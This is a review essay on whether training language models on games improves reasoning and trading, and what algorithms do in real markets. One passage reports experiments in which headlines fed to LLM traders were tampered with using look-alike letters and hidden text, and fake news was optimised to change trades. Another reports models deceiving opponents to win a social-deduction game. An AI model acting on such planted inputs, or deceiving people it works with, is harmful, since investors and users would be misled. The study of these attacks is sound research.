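Some models improve at mathematics even when their rewards carry no information. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

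Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that a technical feature of the training method reinforces whatever the model already tends to do, such as solving problems by writing code. Another is that Qwen had already seen the test. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues for a version of the second explanation, in which the meaningless rewards prompt the model to retrieve memorised answers.

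Earlier training can affect results even between models in the same family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave the same responses and random rewards to two versions of OLMo-2, one of which had trained on about 0.1% more text, and got different results. A gain after game training therefore doesn't by itself show that the model learned anything from the games.

Liu and colleagues knew about this problem and compared self-play with training against two other opponents. Training against an opponent that moved at random made the model collapse, although it still earned rewards. Training against a fixed copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite helped at first, but the gains levelled off as the model learned to exploit that opponent, which it beat in 62.5% of games by step 384. Self-play did better than either, so the choice of opponent matters.

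Neither comparison replaces a run in which the same self-play games end in randomly assigned wins and losses. The results across model families are also mixed. Octothinker, a Llama model further trained on mathematical text, gained four times as much as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Game training may mostly bring out mathematics a model has already absorbed, although the two models also differ in whether they had learned to follow instructions. The gains in science and general knowledge are harder to explain this way. Qwen3-4B-Base improved by 9.5 points on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and by 11.3 on the broader MMLU-Pro.

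### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the win

A model can win at Kuhn poker by learning that a king beats a queen, which is no use in algebra. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, therefore had GPT-4 read the model's reasoning and score it in two ways. The first score, $\varphi$, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for reasoning that would still make sense outside the game. The second, $\psi$, runs from −1 to 1 and is higher if the reasoning deepens and adapts from turn to turn. The training signal becomes

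$$A_{\text{new}}=A\,\varphi+0.2\,\psi$$

Suppose a win has a signal of 0.6. If GPT-4 scores the reasoning at 0.5 for abstraction and 1 for development, the new signal is 0.5. If both scores are zero, the model learns nothing from the win.

Feng and colleagues also reran SPIRAL's published code on Qwen3-4B-Base and got a much smaller improvement. Averaged over the same eight benchmarks, the untrained model scored 33.1%, the model trained with SPIRAL 37.5%, and the one trained with Stratagem 43.3%. SPIRAL's gain was about 4.4 points instead of 10.5, and half of it came from a single benchmark. On another, a set of 40 competition problems, correct answers fell from 20 to 18. The rerun used two graphics chips instead of eight, which may have affected the result, but the gain varies too much between laboratories to be a reliable measure of what models learn from games.

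Stratagem's gain of about 10 points may not come from games alone. GPT-4 rewarded the model for explicit principles and orderly analysis, which help in mathematics whatever the model practises on. Feng and colleagues found that results fell on most benchmarks when they removed the score for development, but they did not test GPT-4's scoring on a task that wasn't a game. The sets of competition problems are also small. One score doubled from 10% to 20% because the model solved three more problems out of 30.

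### Adding a game with several players

Most of these experiments use two-player games, but *GIFT* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes Who's the Spy, which has more players. Each player receives a secret word, and the spy's word differs from the others'. The players describe their words over two rounds and then vote on who the spy is. Lyu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on a combination of this game, tic-tac-toe, simple games defined by payoff tables, and mathematics problems. They then tested the models on general knowledge, reasoning in several subjects, sentence writing and questions about social situations.

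The paper reports that adding games to mathematics training raised the average score of the larger, 7-billion-parameter model from 42.0% to 57.4%. The 42.0% figure appears to be a mistake, because the four scores it should summarise average 52.5%. The untrained model scored 53.4%, so mathematics and games together improved it by 4 points.

Much of that improvement depended on how the researchers combined the tasks. When they mixed mathematics and all three games in each training step, the model averaged 53.0%, slightly below the untrained model's 53.4%. When they rotated through the tasks one at a time, it averaged 57.4%. Training on Who's the Spy alone raised the average only to 54.0%, while tic-tac-toe raised it to 56.3%. The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 41.1% with the best combination of games and mathematics and 38.3% with mathematics alone.

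Training the larger model only on the payoff-table games raised its MATH-500 score from 54.6% to 58.2%, nearly the 58.4% it reached after training on mathematics. This looks like strong transfer, but the gain is 18 problems out of 500, and a related Qwen model improved on the same benchmark when trained with random rewards. Lyu and colleagues did not test any other model family.

### From economics problems to games

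Transfer could also run the other way, from economics to games. In *Reasoning Like an Economist*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on economics questions, covering topics such as auctions, repeated games and common biases in decisions, and then tested it in games it had not practised. The model first learned to imitate 868 correct solutions written by a larger model, then trained by reinforcement learning on 1,800 questions with known answers. It answered 186 of 300 new questions correctly, up from 145.

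Two copies of the model then played each other in ten games, with 20 trials of each. They reached a Nash equilibrium in 59% of trials before the training and 69% afterwards. Results improved in most of the games, but not in the one closest to a market, in which two firms compete. The copies found its equilibrium in 3 of 20 trials before training and 2 afterwards.

Playing the equilibrium more often also does not always help the players. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained model defected in every trial.

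Against a different model, GPT-4o mini, the trained model won 56% of games and the original won 49%. Each played ten games ten times, so the difference is seven wins in 100, which could easily be luck. In a negotiation game, the one closest to a business setting, wins rose from 7 to 9 out of 10. Zhou and colleagues' main results also lack a comparison with a model trained for as long on unrelated questions, so some of the improvement may come from extra practice at general reasoning.

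### Where models stand in public game arenas

Public arenas use games to test models that have already been trained. The largest is Game Arena, which Google DeepMind runs with Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the arena's standings for November 2026, based on 147,015 matches between 39 models in ten games. The matches cost about $1.44 million at list prices. Poker accounted for 72.5% of that because each poker match lasts 100 hands.

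The overall ranking uses Elo ratings, the system chess players use, and gives every game equal weight. These are the top five models:

| Model | Developer | Rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 424 | 416–432 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 361 | 354–368 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 356 | 349–364 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 313 | 306–321 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 284 | 277–290 |

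Carbon's 63-point lead over Argon means it has an expected score of about 59% against Argon. Carbon also cost almost four times as much per turn. The ranking did not include GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available by then.

An overall rating can hide large differences between games. In an earlier release of the ranking, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were rated less than four points apart. In head-to-head play, Opus 5 beat Sol at every board game except chess, while Sol won at poker, by 118 matches to 82, and at bargaining. GENSTRAT's finding that models rank similarly from game to game is therefore true only on average. A firm choosing a negotiator would learn more from the bargaining result than from the overall rating.

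Eight of the ten games have two players, including chess and poker. The other two are contests between pairs, each made up of two copies of one model. Bargaining is the only two-player game that isn't zero-sum. The arena's standings therefore depend mostly on two-player zero-sum games, whose relevance to markets is in doubt, and no match has three or more sides. Plomecka and colleagues list games with more parties and mixed motives as future work.

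Game Arena also has a version of Werewolf, in which villagers talk and vote to identify the werewolves hidden among them. Werewolf is not among the ten games in the November ranking. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places on the Werewolf leaderboard of 22 January 2026. They also led the chess leaderboard at the start of February. These standings go out of date quickly, and by November Gemini 3 Flash was 23rd in the overall ranking.

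The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel tested newer models in Blood on the Clocktower, a similar but more complicated game. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes 386 games that cost about $20,000 to run. GPT-6 Astra did best, with an expected win rate of 92% against Claude Opus 4.6, which was released seven months earlier.

In one game, a member of Astra's evil team suggested that the team's leader accuse it. The good players executed the accused member, later confirmed that it had been evil, and came to trust the leader, who survived and won. Chess and heads-up poker have no equivalent to sacrificing yourself to make a partner more credible. But every player on a team was a copy of the same model, so the evil players never had to work with unfamiliar partners, which both self-play agents and LLMs have had trouble doing.

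*A Robot is Sprinting Towards You* (Liang, 2026) reports a rare test with many separate sides, in which eleven different models fought on a two-dimensional map until one was left. The 30 games cost $482. Grok 4.1 Fast won 43% of them, compared with the 9% expected if all the models were equally skilled, and three models never won. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept proposing alliances and telling the others where it was. A ranking by wins alone would count this only as a weakness. Liang argues that it is a poor way to win a battle royale but closer to what people want from a model in most jobs.

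### A perfect score without opponents

ARC-AGI-3, another well-known test, uses games with no opponents. It puts a player into small, unfamiliar game worlds without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up.

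This is remarkable progress at learning how an unfamiliar world works, a skill that would also help a model in a new market. But the environments contain no rival agents, and their rules stay the same while the player studies them. In trading, a strategy can stop working because other traders have noticed it.

### Trading with real money

In live trading, unlike in the simulated markets, the other traders are real and a model can't have seen future prices in its training data. In the best-known trial, Alpha Arena, the American research company Nof1 gives each model real money to trade without human intervention and publishes the profits and losses. According to *Putting Large AI Models into Real Financial Markets* (Sina, 2026), the aim is to observe how models behave when real money is at stake, not to promote a trading product.

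In Nof1's first season, in October and November 2025, six models each started with $10,000 and traded cryptocurrencies for about two and a half weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max and a DeepSeek model made a profit, and the other four lost money. Nof1 then had eight models trade US shares under four sets of rules, and six of the 32 results were profitable. A University of Hong Kong study of July 2026 extended real-money trials to currencies.

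The crypto season is too small to show that the models traded badly. If each of the six had an even chance of making a profit, four or more would lose money about a third of the time. The stock results look worse. If the 32 results had been independent even bets, six or fewer profits would happen less than once in 3,000 tries. But the same eight models traded the same market over the same period, so one bad fortnight for a popular group of shares could have made most of them lose money together.

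Short trials also can't reliably identify a good trader. A trader with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1 has an average yearly profit as large as the typical variation in its yearly results, a record many fund managers would be pleased with. If its returns follow a normal distribution, it would still lose money in about 41% of seasons the length of Alpha Arena's first, and it would need about 2.7 years of trading to have a 95% chance of being ahead.

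The trials therefore give little support for letting an LLM manage people's savings, but they don't prove that the models have no skill. They also tested models from 2025, and later models have done far better on other tasks.

### What a small account can and cannot test

In practice, each model in Alpha Arena was playing alone, even though the competition ranks the models against one another. An account of $10,000, even with some borrowed money, is too small in any large market for the models to have noticeably affected each other's prices. No large fund had a reason to study what they were doing, either.

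To succeed in these conditions, a model has to forecast prices, decide how much to risk, limit its losses and avoid trading so often that fees use up its profits. Other traders still affect the result, because better-informed ones tend to be on the other side of a bad trade. But the model has nobody to bluff, no cartel to join and no need to hide its intentions, so an excellent poker player would have little chance to use its skills, apart from its judgement about risk.

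Profit in a small account would also be weak evidence that a model could profit with a large one. If the same model managed $1 billion, its orders would move prices, and rivals could learn to predict those orders and trade ahead of them. Testing strategic play would require either accounts large enough for other traders to notice, which would be expensive, or a market small enough that a few thousand dollars is a large order.

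### Do good players make good traders?

No published study appears to compare the same models' results in games and in live trading. The public rankings can't provide that comparison either, because Game Arena's November standings include only models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and so omit both models that made money in Alpha Arena's crypto season.

Six models would be too few in any case, because the rank correlation between their game and trading results would have to be about 0.89, close to an identical order, to pass the usual 5% significance test. In a larger comparison, most models would still be obsolete long before they had the 2.7 years of results needed to measure trading skill. Game Arena retired six models in a single month as newer ones arrived. Researchers could shorten the wait by having each model trade in many markets at once, as long as those markets don't all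 rise and fall together.

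## What records of algorithms in real markets show

In trials such as Alpha Arena, AI models traded with too little money to affect anyone else. Companies have for years used algorithms on a far larger scale to set prices and trade shares and futures. Many of these algorithms are much simpler than an LLM, and some only follow fixed rules. But they face real rivals who respond to them, so their records can show effects of interaction that trials with small accounts can't.

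### Pricing software at German petrol stations

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public office within a minute, and apps pass the prices on to drivers. The rule, introduced in 2013, was meant to increase competition, but it also lets a station's software track rivals' prices all day. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these data to study pricing software that became widely available in Germany in 2017.

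The researchers had prices for about 16,000 stations from January 2016 to December 2018, but they didn't know which stations used the software, because fuel retailers and software sellers keep that secret. In a draft of the paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) therefore looked for sudden changes in three measures of each station's pricing: how often the price changed, how large the changes were, and how quickly the station responded to a rival. For each measure, they found the week with the strongest evidence of a break. If the breaks in at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter.

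Suppose a station goes from four price changes a day to nine in early June, and two weeks later starts to respond to its rivals much faster. Either change alone could have many causes, such as a new manager, but both together look more like new software. About 30% of stations passed this test, most of them in mid-2017, when the software reached the market.

Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarize the final version in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The final version's test drops the size of price changes and adds how strongly a station's prices respond to crude oil prices and to local weather. About 20% of stations pass.

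Comparing adopters with other stations could still be misleading, because well-run stations might be more likely to buy the software and might also earn more without it. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can encourage adoption by training its stations or paying part of the cost, and it is unlikely to base a national decision on conditions at one station.

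### Where margins rose

A station's margin is its price minus tax and the wholesale cost of the fuel. The average was 8.3 cents per litre. The table gives the results from the 2021 draft, which treats each postcode as a separate market.

| Stations in the postcode | Which adopted | Change in average margin |
|---|---|---|
| One | The only station | No significant change |
| Two | One of them | No change |
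| Two | Both | Up 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38% |

Where both stations adopted pricing algorithms, the average pump price rose by 4 cents per litre, or about €2 for a 50-litre tank.

Stations' margins rose only when two programs faced each other, so the gain probably came from how the programs affected each other. If it had come from advantages unrelated to competition, such as predicting demand better or reacting sooner to wholesale prices, then stations with no local rival, and those whose rival still set prices by hand, should also have earned higher margins. Neither group did, and the highest prices at stations with no local rival fell after they adopted the software.

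The stations' behaviour fits this explanation. Once both had adopted pricing algorithms, each was more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station has little reason to cut its price if its rival will match the cut within minutes, whereas a cut that goes unmatched for a day may pay for itself.

Margins didn't start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted. Assad and colleagues took this as a sign that the programs had gradually learned not to undercut each other. However, most stations adopted in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, so for a typical pair the rise is visible for only about half a year.

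### What the petrol data leave open

The size of the effect on margins is uncertain. For pairs where both stations had adopted, the estimate was 28% in Assad's 2020 draft and 38% a year later. The final estimate, for markets with two or three stations that had all adopted, is almost 40%. Over the same period, the estimated gain for an average adopter rose from 9% to about 15%. The finding that margins rose only where every station had adopted is more trustworthy than any of these percentages, because it held in every version even though the test for adoption changed.

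Nobody has checked the inferred adopters against a list of real customers. Stations that bought software before 2016 would show no break, so they would count as non-adopters. A station could also look like an adopter because it was reacting to a rival's software, but this can't have happened everywhere, since the researchers found many pairs with just one adopter. The researchers chose their original measures partly from the marketing of a2i, a Danish software company. A German trade magazine had reported that a2i's software was available in Germany, but the company told the researchers it had never been active there.

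It is also unclear whether the two stations in a pair used the same software. If they did, the supplier could have coordinated their prices, deliberately or not. If they didn't, the two programs must have reached high prices by reacting to each other. These possibilities call for different remedies, and Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of pricing software to learn which is more common.

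The programs may not have learned anything, either. Suppliers advertise machine learning and neural networks but publish few details. The fullest description, of a2i's system, suggests that the system learned to predict sales from past data, but doesn't mention the experimenting with prices that let Q-learners discover how to punish undercutting. Programs may not need to discover this to raise prices. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows that, in theory, prices can rise above the competitive level simply because algorithms react fast and their owners have committed to using them. The paper's model also allows prices to rise when only one firm has the better technology, but they did not rise in the German pairs with one adopter.

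Matched price cuts also don't prove that the stations were punishing each other, since even a firm interested only in today's profit follows a rival's cut to some extent, as in Tran and Yu's simulations. The researchers say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the fuel brands or software companies. In most countries, a company that adopts pricing software without communicating with its rivals doesn't break competition law, even if prices rise as a result.

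Other markets show signs of similar effects. Assad and colleagues cite work by Decarolis and Rovigatti on online advertising auctions, where rival advertisers often bid through the same intermediary. Sharing an intermediary lowered the prices advertisers paid, at the platform's expense. In the United States, tenants filed more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software recommends rents, claiming that it helped landlords coordinate. These are accusations, however, and better pricing software can also help landlords fill empty flats.

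### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the two main market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). The trouble started in the E-mini, the S&P 500 futures contract that Kirilenko and colleagues studied.

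| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth over $4 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had been buying, start to sell as well, and the price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses trading in the E-mini for five seconds |
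| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund company wanted to protect shares it owned from further falls. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes how the company's program sold contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. According to the official report, the company had sold the same number of contracts once before, but that sale took more than five hours and used people as well as programs that took account of price and time.

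A rule based on volume is sensible if high volume means there are plenty of buyers. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500, even though there are no more buyers who want to keep the contracts than before. Much of the volume that afternoon came from this kind of trading, which the official report called a "hot potato" effect. In the 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders accounted for about 49% of all trading, according to the report as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

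Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders kept to their usual pattern when prices fell, buying and reselling quickly and holding very little. So the crash didn't require any of them to malfunction or panic. Testing the fund's program or a fast trader's program on its own would probably have revealed nothing wrong, because the danger came from how the programs responded to one another.

Other programs spread the fall from futures to shares. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, and buyers for many individual stocks disappeared. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

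The five-second pause worked well. Nobody could resell during it, the pressure to sell eased, and buyers had time to place new orders. Regulators then introduced a rule that stopped trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010).

Not everyone accepts that the fund's order caused the crash. The order made up 1.3% of the day's trading in the E-mini, and less than 9% of trading while the program was running. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) says there was no single culprit. Traders were already nervous about economic news from Europe, and sellers were struggling to find buyers before the order arrived. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that some people in the industry also doubted the hot-potato explanation.

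The official report also missed a trader who was bluffing. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, to make other traders think the price was about to fall. They said this had contributed to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing. How much his orders contributed is still disputed. Spoofing works only on traders who draw conclusions from other people's orders, as many programs do.

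### Races between fast traders

Crashes are rare, but fast traders race every minute to take market makers' outdated offers before the market makers can cancel them. For a long time economists could not measure these races, because ordinary market data include the winner's trade but not the orders that arrived too late.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill solved this problem in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). They obtained every message traders sent to the London Stock Exchange over about nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel, and looked for cases where several firms tried to reach the same offer at almost the same moment.

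There was about one race per minute in the shares of each company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the exchange. Races most often lasted between 5 and 10 millionths of a second. They accounted for about a fifth of all trading, and six firms had more than 80% of the wins and losses.

An average race was worth only about half a tick, the smallest amount by which a price can change, but together the races work like a tax of about 0.005% on trading, or £5 on a trade of £100,000. The researchers estimate that removing the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%, and that they are worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is less certain than the others because it is extrapolated from the London data.

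Market makers have to take these races into account, even though the tax is low enough for a small investor to ignore. Winning them takes very different skills from winning at poker. Beyond knowing that its rivals will go for the same offer, a firm mainly needs to be faster than they are. Budish and colleagues have proposed that exchanges collect orders for a fraction of a second and match them all together, so that being a few millionths of a second ahead would be worth almost nothing.

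### Trading signals that fade once others know them

Slower traders also face rivals who learn. Academics have published many signals that seem to predict which shares will do well, such as strong performance over the past year. McLean and Pontiff tracked 97 of these signals in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016). For each one, they compared returns during the period the original researchers studied with returns after that period ended and returns after publication.

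Returns were 26% lower between the end of the original study period and publication, and 58% lower after publication. A strategy that made 1% a month in the original data would have made 0.74% a month before publication and 0.42% afterwards. The first drop can't be a response to the published article. Some of it is probably luck, since researchers are more likely to notice and publish a pattern that happened to be strong in their data. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop of 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it.

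Two other findings support them. Returns held up better for shares that are risky or hard to trade, where acting on a signal costs more. After a signal was published, the shares it picked out also began to move more like those picked out by other published signals, as they would if the same investors were buying both.

A trading signal loses value when other traders learn it, because they can buy the same shares earlier, even if they aren't targeting the trader who found it. In a board game such as chess, people also study published openings and prepare replies, but a sound opening remains sound because the rules fix what each position is worth.

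A trading program that learns from old prices will find patterns that have since become less profitable. A firm that discovers its own signals can protect them by keeping them secret, but LLMs have presumably read much of the published research. If many investors ask similar models for advice, the published signals could lose their value even faster.

However, the average signal kept about two-fifths of its original return before trading costs, so the market's response to the new knowledge removed only part of its value.

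### How far learning agents trade now

None of these records involves agents like the LLMs in the previous trials, and surveys suggest that such agents still do little trading for large firms. In the 2024 survey of UK financial companies by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, only 2% of AI uses, across all kinds of finance, involved fully autonomous decisions. The two regulators planned a new survey for 2026. The Dutch regulator also found that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was not widespread.

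Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a conference of central bankers in June 2026 that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly (*Agents of change*, 2026). The investment company Man Group, for example, has a research system called AlphaGPT that comes up with trading ideas, writes the code for them and tests them on past data, according to the CFA Institute.

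The traders who told St. Clair in November 2026 that agents were still "a long way off" have an obvious interest in that being true, and some of their bosses disagree. *AI could shrink trader roles* reports that senior managers at DekaBank and BNP Paribas's asset management arm consider hedging, managing risk positions and bond trading ready for automation. One manager wondered whether to replace ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager.

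Agents have spread faster among small investors. Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* reports that brokers besides Robinhood began connecting AI agents to their platforms in 2026. The effect on the market depends mainly on how many of these investors use the same few models, and there seem to be no public figures on that.

### Harm that has happened and harm that regulators expect

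In October 2025 Jonathan Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Breeden's letter to the committee the following April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), gave much the same assessment but warned that the risks could grow rapidly. The Bank is therefore mainly concerned about future risks. The best-documented harm comes from older programs.

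| Harm | Kind of program | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden crash and recovery | Mostly fixed rules | Records of trades on 6 May 2010 |
| Cost of speed races | Fast programs that don't need to learn | Messages to the London Stock Exchange |
| Higher petrol margins | Unclear, though suppliers advertise machine learning | Prices in Germany, with adoption inferred |
| Trading agents that hold back together | Learning programs | Simulated markets only |
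| Herding by AI agents | LLMs | Warnings and early simulations |

Herding itself is an old problem. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes hedge funds that use borrowed money to follow similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. The Bank's market contacts suggest that some of these funds had recently cut their positions in French bonds, which helped push up the interest rate France pays. The report doesn't attribute this to AI, but it shows that traders with similar strategies can move a large market together, whether or not a program makes their decisions.

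Breeden fears that AI agents could do the same if they respond similarly to the same prompts or events, particularly in a crisis. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee looked at the same problem that November, including how agents at different institutions might affect one another. Hall's warning earlier in the month, according to Jakubowski, also covered the supply of willing buyers and sellers, which ran out in 2010.

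LLMs may not herd more than people do. In some laboratory-style experiments, they relied more on their own information and followed the crowd less than human investors had, although instructions to maximise profit could make them follow it. How much they herd may depend on whether the agents share a model, a prompt and a news source.

If LLM traders share a source of news, others could also exploit them by tampering with it. Ren and colleagues review experiments in which researchers altered the headlines that LLM traders read. In one, tampering on a single day with look-alike letters and hidden text lowered a year's return by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.7 in the worst case. In another, a program wrote fake financial news and used the agents' reactions to improve it. About 27% of its items changed a trade. No one made money at the agents' expense in these tests, but a real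 opponent would have a strong reason to try, as Sarao did with simpler programs.

### Simulations and rules for trading agents

The Bank of England is trying to find out how agents would behave together before they become common. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, launched *Project Logos* with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project puts LLM agents in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market. According to BIS's outline of *Project Logos* (2026), the researchers will compare these agents with ones that follow simple rules, look for what makes the LLM agents trade alike, see whether they amplify price moves under stress, and test ways of changing their behaviour.

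The comparison with rule-based agents could show whether LLMs add a new danger or only repeat an old one. But the simulation has the problem that Nigmatulin and colleagues found in simulated order flow. If its prices respond wrongly to large orders, it could make herding look much more or less dangerous than it is. Firms may also have replaced the tested models by the time the results appear.

The Bank has run a similar exercise with people, a crisis simulation over several rounds in which financial firms said what they would do, learned what the others had done, and revised their plans. Testing each firm separately would have missed those revisions. Breeden wants to use AI in such exercises too, possibly with a detailed digital copy of the financial system.

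Breeden also raised the idea of giving agents public goals, such as keeping markets stable. Another option is a switch that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty models caused a collapse. The 2010 pause is encouraging because five seconds were enough for buyers to return, but those buyers disagreed with the sellers about what the contract was worth. If most traders relied on similar models, they might all still want to sell after a pause.

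Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, described Breeden's June speech as a possible change of direction for the Bank, which had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough. Breeden said that nobody had designed those rules with autonomous agents in mind, and that a person could not realistically approve everything an agent does. Ren and colleagues note that new US guidance on managing model risk at banks, which took effect in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI.

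European rules already require firms to test trading algorithms, monitor them as they run and keep records of their orders. These records show what an LLM agent bought or sold but not why, and the agent's own explanation may be wrong. None of the studies that Ren and colleagues reviewed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. US regulators took almost five months to publish their account of the flash crash, even though it happened in one afternoon and the program at its centre followed a simple rule.

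## Where methods from game-playing have been put to use

Research on games has contributed little to the fast traders and fixed-rule programs in real market records, but a lot to other systems. Methods developed for Go and poker have helped speed up list sorting on ordinary computers, and a company founded by poker researchers says its agents trade billions of dollars of US shares every day. In most such cases, the developers first had to change the problem, often by removing the other players.

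### AlphaZero's search without an opponent

In October 2022 DeepMind introduced AlphaTensor, a relative of AlphaZero that looks for faster ways to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers that neural networks multiply constantly. The textbook method for two 2×2 matrices uses eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. If $a_{12}$ is the entry in row 1 and column 2 of the first matrix, and $b_{12}$ the same entry of the second, the seven products are

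$$\begin{aligned}
m_1&=(a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}) & m_2&=(a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11}\\
m_3&=a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) & m_4&=a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11})\\
m_5&=(a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22} & m_6&=(a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12})\\
m_7&=(a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22})
\end{aligned}$$

Adding and subtracting these gives every entry of the answer. For example, the top right entry is $m_3+m_5$. The two $a_{11}b_{22}$ terms cancel, leaving the correct value, $a_{11}b_{12}+a_{12}b_{22}$.

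Saving one multiplication in eight matters because the entries can themselves be matrices, so the saving compounds. Strassen's method, applied twice, multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

AlphaTensor treats the search for such methods as a game:

1. The position is a three-dimensional grid of numbers that records which products each entry of the answer needs. For 4×4 matrices it has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cells.
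2. A move picks one multiplication, such as $m_3$, and the entries of the answer that it counts towards. The program subtracts that multiplication's contribution from the grid.
3. Each move costs a point, and the game ends when every cell is zero.

AlphaTensor looks for ways to multiply matrices by playing a game in which the completed sequence of moves gives a working algorithm. Anyone can check the algorithm by multiplying out the brackets. According to Google DeepMind (2022), AlphaTensor started with no knowledge of existing methods, rediscovered Strassen's and then found faster ones. For 4×4 matrices in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, it found a method that uses 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's. Applied recursively six times to 4,096×4,096 matrices, the method needs about 78% as many multiplications as Strassen's, since $(47/49)^6 \approx 0.78$.

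The program still combines a neural network with a search, as AlphaZero does. But it has no opponent, so there is no equilibrium to find and nobody who could exploit it. It also lacks the rival that self-play provides, which gets harder to beat as the program improves. The researchers partly replaced this rival with puzzles they made by adding together random multiplications to produce a grid, so they already knew a solution to each one.

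AlphaDev applied the same approach to computer code, adding one low-level instruction at a time and earning rewards for programs that were correct and fast. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes how AlphaDev shortened a routine for sorting three numbers from 18 instructions to 17. The original routine computed the smallest of A, B and C, but an earlier step had already ensured that B was no larger than C, so computing the smaller of A and B was enough.

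AlphaDev, a system based on the game-playing program AlphaZero, found faster sorting routines that were added to a standard C++ library. Google DeepMind (2023) notes that billions of people rely on sorting algorithms every day. The new routines were up to 70% faster for lists of five items but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. It had LLMs rewrite programs and kept the best ones, rather than using AlphaZero-style search. Like the algorithm behind the earlier discoveries, it tried huge numbers of solutions and scored them automatically.

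### Random patrols

Security patrols, like players in a game, face an opponent. In 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program from Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California, to decide when to set up road checkpoints and where to send dog patrols. ARMOR draws on game theory rather than on any program that learned to play a game.

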